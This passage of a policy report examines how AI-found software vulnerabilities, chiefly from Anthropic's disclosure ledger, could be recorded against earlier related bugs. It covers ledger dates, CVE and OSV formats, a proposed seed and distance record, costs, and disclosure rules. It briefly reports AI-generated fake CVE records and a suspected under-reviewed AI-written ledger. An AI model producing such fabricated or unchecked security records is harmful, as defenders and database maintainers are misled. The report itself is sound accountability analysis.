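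The ledger's "date committed" is weak evidence of what Anthropic knew before a bug became public. The date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. On the FreeBSD card, for example, Anthropic gives the commitment time as 20 March 2026 at 06:19 Pacific time. But the hashed document records its own creation time as 14 May, so Anthropic can hardly have computed the hash before then. FreeBSD's advisory had been public for seven weeks by that point, so the hash is no evidence of what Anthropic knew about this bug before everybody else did.

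The commitment time matches the document's discovery time to the minute, which suggests that Anthropic copied one from the other. Readers can't rely on the discovery time for the run date, because the same card lists 19 March, a day earlier, as the date of the report to FreeBSD. The discovery time may record when somebody logged the bug.

An innocent explanation for the dates is that Anthropic launched the ledger in May and added older findings to it. A reader who wants a firmer date needs a copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved. If an archive captured a hash on 1 June, the hashed document existed by then.

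Suppose the developer in the photo album example hashes its record of the caption bug in October and leaves out the earlier title bug. In December a critic points out the resemblance, and the developer replies that it had known all along. That may be true, but the hash can't confirm it. The developer also can't quietly add the title bug to the old document, because under Anthropic's rules an edit produces a new hash and a new entry, and the old entry becomes "withdrawn".

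Hashing a distance grade by itself wouldn't keep it secret, because anyone could hash the five possible grades and see which one matched. A CVE number hashed on its own would be almost as easy to recover, because the full list of CVE numbers is public.

Readers may have to wait a long time to check any of this. In July, Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) counted more than 150 findings that had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline without any new publication on the ledger. Anthropic added a large batch about a month later. Garrity cautions that the ledger's reveal dates don't always match the day the details appeared. The FreeBSD finding has a reveal date of 2 June on its card, but Garrity could not find it on the ledger a week later.

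### "Duplicate" and "withdrawn"

The ledger does record one relation between bugs, which is that they are the same bug. But Anthropic uses two labels for this in three ways:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Duplicate" as a ledger status | Anthropic found the same bug twice, and another entry covers it |
| "Duplicate" as a verdict on a finding card | The bug was already known, or somebody had reported it separately |
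| "Withdrawn" | Anthropic retracted the finding, learned that it duplicated a known issue, or edited the details and made a new entry |

A bug that outsiders already knew about gets grade 0 on the illustrative distance scale. Such bugs can carry the card verdict or the "withdrawn" label. Before the details are public, a withdrawn entry shows only its hash and commitment date, so a reader can't tell a known bug from a mistake or a routine edit. Once the details are public, Anthropic gives the reason for the withdrawal only if it has recorded one. People outside the company therefore can't count the grade 0 findings.

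Of the 2,736 ledger entries Garrity examined around the start of September, 245 were withdrawn and only two were marked as duplicates. Anthropic had marked many more entries as duplicates by November, when it lowered its totals for all reports to maintainers, for direct reports and for acknowledgements.

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but it also shows that even the easiest comparison is hard. Anthropic had every detail of both bugs in each pair and still counted many of them twice. Finding an earlier related bug in another project would be harder, because Anthropic would have to search records that other people wrote, often in different terms.

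### Findings and identifiers that don't match one to one

A report that names a prior bug needs an identifier for it. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish through GitHub. One finding can have both, so the total is not a count of bugs.

Findings and identifiers don't always match one to one. Three overflow findings in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, share three GitHub advisories, each of which points to all three findings. At least four findings have two CVE numbers each. One is a FreeBSD finding whose title names two flaws, which would explain the two numbers. Another is a wolfSSL finding whose title describes only one overflow. Its second number might be for a closely related bug, or for a first patch that was incomplete, as happened with Kerberos in 2007.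 The dashboard doesn't give the reason, which someone tracing a variant would want to know.

Anthropic's identifiers can change too. In June, Garrity linked CVE-2026-26980, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, to finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. The November dashboard lists the same CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. A duplicate entry or an edit could explain the difference. A report that cites a prior bug should therefore give its CVE number or fixing commit as well as the AI developer's identifier.

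Garrity found larger mismatches around the start of September. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, but the ledger contained 82. He suspects that AI wrote part of the ledger and that people haven't reviewed it enough. Some of the gap could exist because Anthropic leaves out identifiers until the disclosure window has closed and the record is public, but that would not explain why two of its public lists differed.

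### CVE records

The official record for FreeBSD's bug, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) reproduces in full, does not mention the earlier Kerberos bug. The record has a title, a description, the affected versions, a link to FreeBSD's advisory, the weakness label CWE-121 (stack-based buffer overflow) and a credit to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". FreeBSD wrote the main part, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added a severity score and a link to a published exploit.

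The CVE Program requires only a few items in a record, such as the affected products and public references, and permits many optional ones. FreeBSD could have added a link to MIT's 2007 advisory and tagged it "related". But that tag would not have shown whether the two bugs shared a mistake, a fix or just a topic, and the weakness label is too general to show this either.

When two numbers turn out to cover the same bug, the format lets the programme reject one record and name the other as its replacement. It appears to have no equivalent field for a bug that is a variant of another.

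Even a dedicated seed field would often stay empty, because the people who write the record usually didn't run the search. FreeBSD's developers could have looked up the Kerberos bug, but they couldn't know what was in Claude's prompt unless Anthropic told them.

The CVE Program is testing an arrangement that could help with this. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign some CVE numbers themselves for an initial six months. If the maintainer doesn't belong to the programme and nobody else has published a record within 72 hours, the AI company can write it. The company that has the seed information would then also write the CVE record.

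The pilot's rules include human validation, a complete weakness label and a check for duplicate or overlapping findings, but nothing about seeds or variants. A company that checks for overlap has already done part of the search for the nearest prior bug, but the rules don't require it to publish what it found.

GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities, has adapted the CVE format for its own records. It describes a small set of required fields with optional extensions, and the extensions could be a convenient place to try out a field that records how a vulnerability relates to earlier bugs.

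### Other formats

Other common formats differ in how well they can express that one bug is a variant of another, that the same fix works for both, or that the search for one started from the other.

| Format | "Variant of" | "Same fix as" | "Found from" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A link tagged "related", or free text | Free text | Free text |
| OSV | A "related" entry, without the kind of relation | Only if one commit fixed both | Free text |
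| CSAF 2.0 | Free text or a link | Free text | Free text |
| "Fixes:" line | No | No | No |
| Project Zero's root-cause analyses | Yes, in prose | Yes, in prose | Yes, as the analyst's guess |

OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is a machine-readable format for bugs in open-source packages. It has one field for aliases, which are other identifiers of the same bug, and another for related bugs. The field for related bugs is the closest that any of the machine-readable formats comes to "variant of". An OSV entry for the FreeBSD bug could list CVE-2007-3999 as related, but an entry for the OpenBSD SACK bug could also list the 2019 bug, which shares little with it except a function. Software that read both entries would treat a grade 1 relation and a grade 3 relation as the same.

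OSV entries can also list the commits that introduced and fixed a bug. If two entries name the same fixing commit, one change repaired both bugs. A fix shared between projects is harder to spot because each project makes its own commit, as MIT and FreeBSD did. Someone has to discover that MIT's patch would also have worked on FreeBSD's code, and OSV has no field for recording this.

Companies use CSAF, the Common Security Advisory Framework, to publish advisories that customers' software can read. The "relationships" section in version 2.0 covers only relationships between products, such as a library that comes with an operating system. An author who wants to connect two vulnerabilities has to do so in a note or a reference.

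The "Fixes:" line that Linux kernel developers add to a commit message is much simpler. It names the earlier commit that introduced the bug. For the photo album's caption bug, the line would name the 2015 commit that added the file and omit the 2019 patch for the title bug. It helps developers date a bug and decide which releases need the fix. It can also reveal a connection between bugs by accident, if the commit that introduced the new bug was itself a fix for an old one.

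Project Zero's root-cause analyses of exploited zero-days come closest to covering all three statements. The template has headings for the commit that introduced the bug, an analysis of the patch, the bug's historical context and any variants the analyst found. It also includes a question about how somebody might have discovered the bug, with variant analysis as one possibility. The analyst has to guess, because attackers don't publish their methods, but an AI developer could answer the question from the record of the run.

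An expert has to research each of these analyses, though. Project Zero could do that for a few dozen exploited bugs a year, but Anthropic reported about 3,500 vulnerabilities between May and November. The analyses are also written as prose, so a database can't use them to count variants. Stone had to judge bug by bug which of the year's zero-days were variants.

### Counting the bugs credited to Anthropic

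Databases struggle even with the simpler question of who found a bug. On 15 April 2026, VulnCheck searched the full CVE database for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. In 35 of them, the bug was in Anthropic's own tools or in related software. The other 40 credited Anthropic or its collaborators:

| Product | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 28 |
| wolfSSL | 9 |
| NGINX Plus | 1 |
| FreeBSD | 1 |
| OpenSSL | 1 |

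VulnCheck could tie only the FreeBSD bug explicitly to Project Glasswing, and it needed Anthropic's announcement as well as the CVE record to do so. VulnCheck warns that credits aren't standardised, so any count based on them will be incomplete. Some records credit a list of people "using Claude from Anthropic", and others credit the company Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". One wolfSSL record credits "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" and doesn't mention a model. The OpenSSL record names two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic, without indicating who found the bug first or with what tools.

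VulnCheck's summary attributes ten bugs to the work with Calif.io, counting all nine wolfSSL bugs and the NGINX bug. The correct number is nine, because VulnCheck's own list credits one of the wolfSSL bugs to Carlini alone.

Later counts are higher and use different methods. In July, Garrity counted 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's findings. Anthropic's November figure of 230 also includes some that were not yet public. The public CVE list on the November dashboard contains only 11 of VulnCheck's original 40, and omits all 28 Firefox bugs and the OpenSSL one. The Firefox records were published in February and March, so the disclosure window can't explain their absence. Anthropic may have left them out because it reported them through its separate work with Mozilla. To get a full list of the bugs Anthropic helped find, a reader has to combine the dashboard with a search of the CVE credits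 and remove the duplicates by hand.

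## Whether a reporting convention is feasible

Some developers already publish parts of a finding's history, such as its seed or the commit that introduced the bug. It is less clear whether they could routinely publish the full history for thousands of findings, and whether readers could trust it.

### A minimum record

The record below is an illustration, and no developer or database uses it. It has just enough detail for a reader to check the comparison with earlier bugs. The example entries describe the photo album's caption bug, based on the assumption that the programmer copied the title function to write the caption function.

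| Item | Example entry | When the developer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (or "none supplied"), plus any self-selected seed | The 2019 commit, supplied by a person | At discovery |
| Inputs and access | Prompt attached. Whole program and its commit history, no internet | At discovery |
| Nearest prior bug | The title bug. Searched the file's history and the project's advisories up to 5 October 2026 | After research |
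| Code lineage | Caption function copied from the title function. File copied from a slide-show program in 2015 | After research |
| Shared fix (yes, no or untested) | Yes, tested | After research and a test |
| Seed distance | 1 | Soon after discovery |
| Prior-bug distance | 1 | After research |
| Grader | An employee of the developer. No outside check yet | At grading |

The two distances use the illustrative scale from 0 (the same bug) to 4 (no related bug found). The numbers of seeds and runs describe the whole search, so the developer can publish them once for each batch of findings.

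The developer can fill in the first two rows, the seed and the inputs, from its own logs, though somebody has to read the run's log to spot a seed the AI selected itself. If the developer deletes the logs, nobody can reconstruct these rows, but anyone can still search public archives for the nearest prior bug ten years later. It therefore makes sense to require the seed and inputs for every finding, and the rows that need research only for some.

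Database designers have already solved similar problems. GCVE, the decentralised numbering system, has an extension for records that software drafts from a patch. It links the record to the patch, the software and the model, and shows whether the software received only part of the patch. Another extension, GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), lets a publisher state that no AI helped to write a record, so readers don't have to interpret an empty field. Both extensions cover writing records rather than finding bugs, but a report could likewise state "none supplied" instead of leaving a field empty.

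### What the research would cost

If the researched rows take 30 minutes per finding, covering the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed by November 2026 would take about 2,540 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A random sample of 200 would take 100 hours.

The sample would be precise enough for most purposes. In 19 samples out of 20, the share of findings with a particular grade lies within this distance of the true share:

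margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share and *n* is the sample size. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, where it is about 7 percentage points for 200 findings. Halving it would take 800 findings and 400 hours.

The margin of error hardly depends on how many findings there are. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Researching all of them would take 64,500 hours, but a random sample of 200 would take 100 hours and have the same margin. The practical difficulty would be drawing the sample, since the partners are separate organisations and may want to keep their bugs private.

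A sample of 200 is less useful for rare grades. If none of the 200 findings received a 4, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 76 of the 5,087. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a model ever finds unfamiliar bugs would need a larger sample.

Thirty minutes is also optimistic. It is enough to read the history of one file and a list of advisories, but probably not to find a 2005 erratum and read its patch, as the OpenBSD bug required. At four hours per finding, the sample would take 800 hours. The graders could instead keep to half an hour and correct for the predecessors they miss. If they found a close predecessor for 30% of the sample, and tests on known pairs showed that a half-hour search finds 70% of predecessors, the true share would be about 43% (0.30 / 0.70). This correction works only if the known pairs are about as hard to match as the bugs in the sample.

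Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, 100 hours of work by one grader would cost $15,000, and a second independent grader would bring the total to $30,000. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on its search of OpenBSD alone.

Skilled reviewers are scarcer. Anthropic says human triage limits how fast it can disclose bugs, and it has confirmed many that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. An expert who spends an hour comparing a bug with earlier ones could have used that hour to get another bug fixed. That would justify refusing 2,540 hours of research, but it is a weak reason to refuse 100. The graders also needn't be drawn from the same few experts, since tracing code through old commits takes patience and programming knowledge but no skill in writing exploits.

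Maintainers shouldn't have to do any of this work. In July 2026, more than 700 people registered for a forum on AI-found bugs, and the CVE Program (2026) published notes from it. Some participants described getting at least ten times as many reports as before. Stig Palmquist, who works with maintainers of Perl packages, complained that long AI-written reports make real bugs harder to assess, and asked that reports include only what is needed to understand and reproduce a problem.

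A developer should therefore keep most of the record out of its report to the maintainer, though the line that names the earlier bug and its patch is worth including. The CVE Program already expects AI companies in its pilot to propose a fix where feasible and to answer reasonable questions about alternatives. A patch that another project has used for years, and that the developer has tested on the new bug, would be a good proposal.

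### When naming a seed is dangerous

If the developer publishes the 2019 commit as its seed while the caption bug is still unfixed, an attacker can repeat the AI system's search by reading the commit, seeing which check the programmer had forgotten, and looking for other places where it is missing. Naming the lineage can be even riskier because it shows attackers which other programs contain the code.

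The developer can reduce this risk by sealing the record when it reports the bug and opening it later, as Anthropic already does with a finding's other details.

The seed and lineage should become public only with the full technical details. Suppose Anthropic reports a critical bug on 10 January 2027 and the maintainers release a patch on 30 January. Under the policy that takes effect that month, Anthropic would aim to share details with defenders when the patch comes out, but would generally wait until about 1 March to publish the full details. People can install the patch without knowing the seed, so they lose little by waiting to learn it.

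The end of one bug's disclosure window doesn't make it safe to reveal related bugs, because another project with the same code might still be vulnerable after 1 March. Anthropic's policy has a clause for patterns that affect many projects, under which it aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information they need before the finding becomes public. A developer could apply this clause to only the lineage row of the record, marking it "withheld until 1 June" and publishing the rest. Without a date, the developer could withhold an embarrassing earlier bug indefinitely.

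Secrecy is also risky, because the maintainers of a copy that the developer doesn't know about can't fix it until somebody publishes the lineage. Once a patch is public, attackers can work out the mistake by comparing the old and new code. Disclosing a seed from the same project then gives them little extra help, and most of the remaining danger comes from naming other programs. Withholding those names for a limited time seems a reasonable compromise.

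### Who can be trusted to fill it in

A bug that looks new makes better publicity than a copy of an old one, and the AI's developer controls the search for predecessors. It could read one file's history, stop there and truthfully report that it had found none. A developer that searched thoroughly would report more close predecessors and look worse than a competitor that made little effort.

Outside graders would help. The security firms that already rate severity for Anthropic have the details of unpatched bugs and experience in keeping them confidential. But they work for Anthropic, which matters more here because grading distance takes more judgement than confirming a crash. Someone outside the company should draw the random sample. The graders should also receive a few pairs of bugs already known to be related, unmarked among the others, so that readers can see how many predecessors the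 graders missed.

Garrity criticised Anthropic's ledger for giving severity ratings without the scores behind them, so readers cannot see why Claude rates so many bugs so highly. A distance grade published without naming the nearest prior bug would have the same fault, and critics could not suggest a closer bug.

Graders also need to confirm that the earlier bug exists. The software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, according to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026). The fake CVEs had still reached the US government's official database, so a similarity search could return one as the nearest prior bug. Where possible, the record should cite a commit in an established project's history, which is much harder to fake. Software could do the first check. Jessy Ayala of the University of California,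 Irvine, told the CVE forum about MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions in a vulnerability report exist.

Research that Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented at the forum supports leaving the final grade to a person. Language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the specific weakness label, and they often chose the wrong label from the right family. Telling a grade 2 from a grade 3 requires a similarly fine judgement about root causes.

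### Lessons from patents and medical trials

Patent applicants have much the same incentive as AI developers, since they gain if their invention looks new. Under USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith*, inventors, attorneys and everyone else substantively involved in a US patent application must tell the patent office about any information they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. The office also encourages them to examine the closest earlier information, but the duty covers only what they know, so it doesn't require them to search.

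The National Law Review explains that courts have held patents unenforceable when applicants knew of material earlier work and did not disclose it. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand the applicant's digital search records to show what the applicant knew.

This rule would suit the seed and inputs well, because the developer knows them and can prove it with its logs. The patent rule on wilful blindness would carry over too. The patent office quotes a court decision that an applicant with notice of information that appears material can't ignore it to escape the duty to disclose. If an agent's log mentioned the Kerberos bug before the agent reported the FreeBSD one, the developer would have to disclose that.

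The patent rule also sensibly limits what people must disclose. Under its official text on eCFR, nobody has to submit information that isn't material, and information that merely repeats what is already on file isn't material. A bug record likewise needs to name the closest earlier bug, and perhaps a rival candidate, but not every bug with the same weakness label.

Requiring developers to disclose only the nearest prior bug they already know of would work badly, because a developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose. Patent law can tolerate some ignorance because an examiner searches independently before granting a patent, but nobody examines a blog post about a zero-day before it is published. A bug record therefore has to include the scope and date of the search, or an outsider has to do the search.

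Medicine provides better evidence on whether a reporting checklist changes what people write. CONSORT, which many medical journals endorse, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials, and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five.

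These results are encouraging but weak. Journals that endorse CONSORT may be more careful in other ways, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Endorsement can also mean anything from mentioning CONSORT in the instructions for authors to rejecting incomplete reports. A checklist for AI-found bugs would probably lead to more complete reports, though many developers would still leave gaps unless somebody checked their reports. A checklist can directly improve only completeness, so a trial report or bug record with every item filled in can still be wrong.

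### Who needs to know

Many defenders would reasonably question why they should care how close a vulnerability lies to earlier bugs. More than 67,000 new CVEs had appeared by 18 September 2026, and one forecast put the year's total at about 96,000, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). Matt Hartman of the Merlin Group told SC Media that defenders need to know whether a flaw is exploitable, whether anyone is exploiting it and what it affects. Only a small share of the year's CVEs needs fast action, and that share has held steady, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

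The objection is correct for someone deciding what to patch this week. A distance grade doesn't belong in a security alert, because it wouldn't help with that decision and might mislead an administrator who took "similar to an old bug" to mean "less dangerous".

A maintainer or Linux distributor who learns about a bug's lineage can check other copies of the code, which is how both of FreeBSD's copies were fixed together. Researchers who count how often bugs return could use the records instead of judging each case from scratch, as Stone had to.

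Reporting this distance would most help those who judge what a model can do, including evaluators, regulators and the companies that decide who gets access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest security models partly because attackers could use them to find bugs. If most of a model's findings were near copies of fixed bugs, those restrictions would protect less than they seem to, since Wu and colleagues found that smaller models can do this kind of search when they start from old fixes. The best response would then be to search for variants of every past fix before attackers do. If many findings had no close predecessor, restricting the model would make more sense. The total number of bugs is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help in choosing between these responses.

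### What current rules require

No current rule appears to require anyone to report the seed, the nearest prior bug or a distance grade. The main laws on AI transparency concern the risks of a whole model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess dangers such as cyberattacks and to report to the EU's AI Office. A developer could use distance grades as evidence in either kind of report, but neither the Act nor the code seems to require it to record how one bug relates to another.

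The CVE Program comes closer because it deals with individual bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking part in its pilot for AI companies (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), but its rules don't require them to report seeds or similar earlier bugs.

Those rules could still change. The programme will formally review the pilot when it finishes and may then modify, extend or end it. In August 2026 its board asked for a small group to examine duplicate handling and credit for AI-enabled discoveries, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The group may recommend adjustments or conclude that none are needed. The question of seeds fits naturally into the discussion of credit, because a record that credits an AI system might also mention the earlier human discovery the system started from.

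### Three routes to adoption

| Route | Best suited to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice by AI developers | Seed, inputs and access | Can start at once | Developers can leave out unflattering entries |
| A field in vulnerability databases | Nearest prior bug, lineage, shared fix | Anyone can search it, and others can add to it | Slow to change, and most authors don't know the seed |
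| Requirements set by outside evaluators | Distance grades for a random sample | Independent check against the logs | Covers few claims and needs the developer's cooperation |

Voluntary reporting is the easiest way to begin, because Anthropic would only have to add fields to a document it already writes for each finding. But if other laboratories used different fields or definitions, readers couldn't compare their reports, and the most open developer might suffer for its openness.

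GCVE has gone furthest towards a database field for similarity to earlier bugs. In the GCVE (2026) format, a record can list its relationships to other vulnerabilities, each with a type such as "equal", "overlap" or "possibly_related". None of the types means "variant of" or "same fix as", but the list is open, so GCVE could add both without redesigning the format. GCVE's rules for identifiers already mention parent and child vulnerabilities, with a fork or a variant as examples.

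The CVE Program's format reaches far more people and will be harder to change. A working group on quality maintains it, according to the CVE Project's *CVE Record Format*. Participants in the July forum ranked the format among the areas that most need work, but also mentioned that record formats are difficult to change quickly. At the same forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for CVE information to better capture relationships between vulnerabilities. He meant bugs that attackers combine in one attack, but a field for those relationships could also record variants.

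Several official bodies are reconsidering vulnerability data. The US standards agency NIST has asked for ideas on preparing its National Vulnerability Database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the wider CVE system. According to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), the cybersecurity agency CISA has published a framework for better CVE records, but the framework sets no deadlines.

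The US government also has a new vulnerability coordination programme, Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider its promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That purpose has little to do with tracing how a bug relates to earlier ones.

The most we could expect from databases soon is an optional field. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by early August, and Katie Noble, a member of the CVE Program's board, told a conference that she doubted the programme could keep up. Requiring people to research every bug's predecessors would slow a system that is already struggling to assign identifiers.

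Outside evaluators could enforce a reporting convention, as journal editors do for medical trials. Before endorsing a claim that a model finds new vulnerabilities, an evaluator could ask for the seed and inputs, read a selection of the logs and grade a random sample. This would cover only the headline claims in system cards and launch posts, but people use those claims to judge what a model can do. The evaluator would need access to unpatched bugs and the developer's logs, which currently requires the developer's consent.

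The three routes can work together. Developers could record seeds and inputs for every finding from now on, evaluators could grade a sample, and databases could add relationships as people discover them. A single developer could test most of this on its next batch of findings with about 200 hours of work from two outside graders. If the graders often disagreed even when they had found the same prior bug, the developer could drop the numerical grades and still publish the name of the nearest prior bug, which is more useful than the grades.
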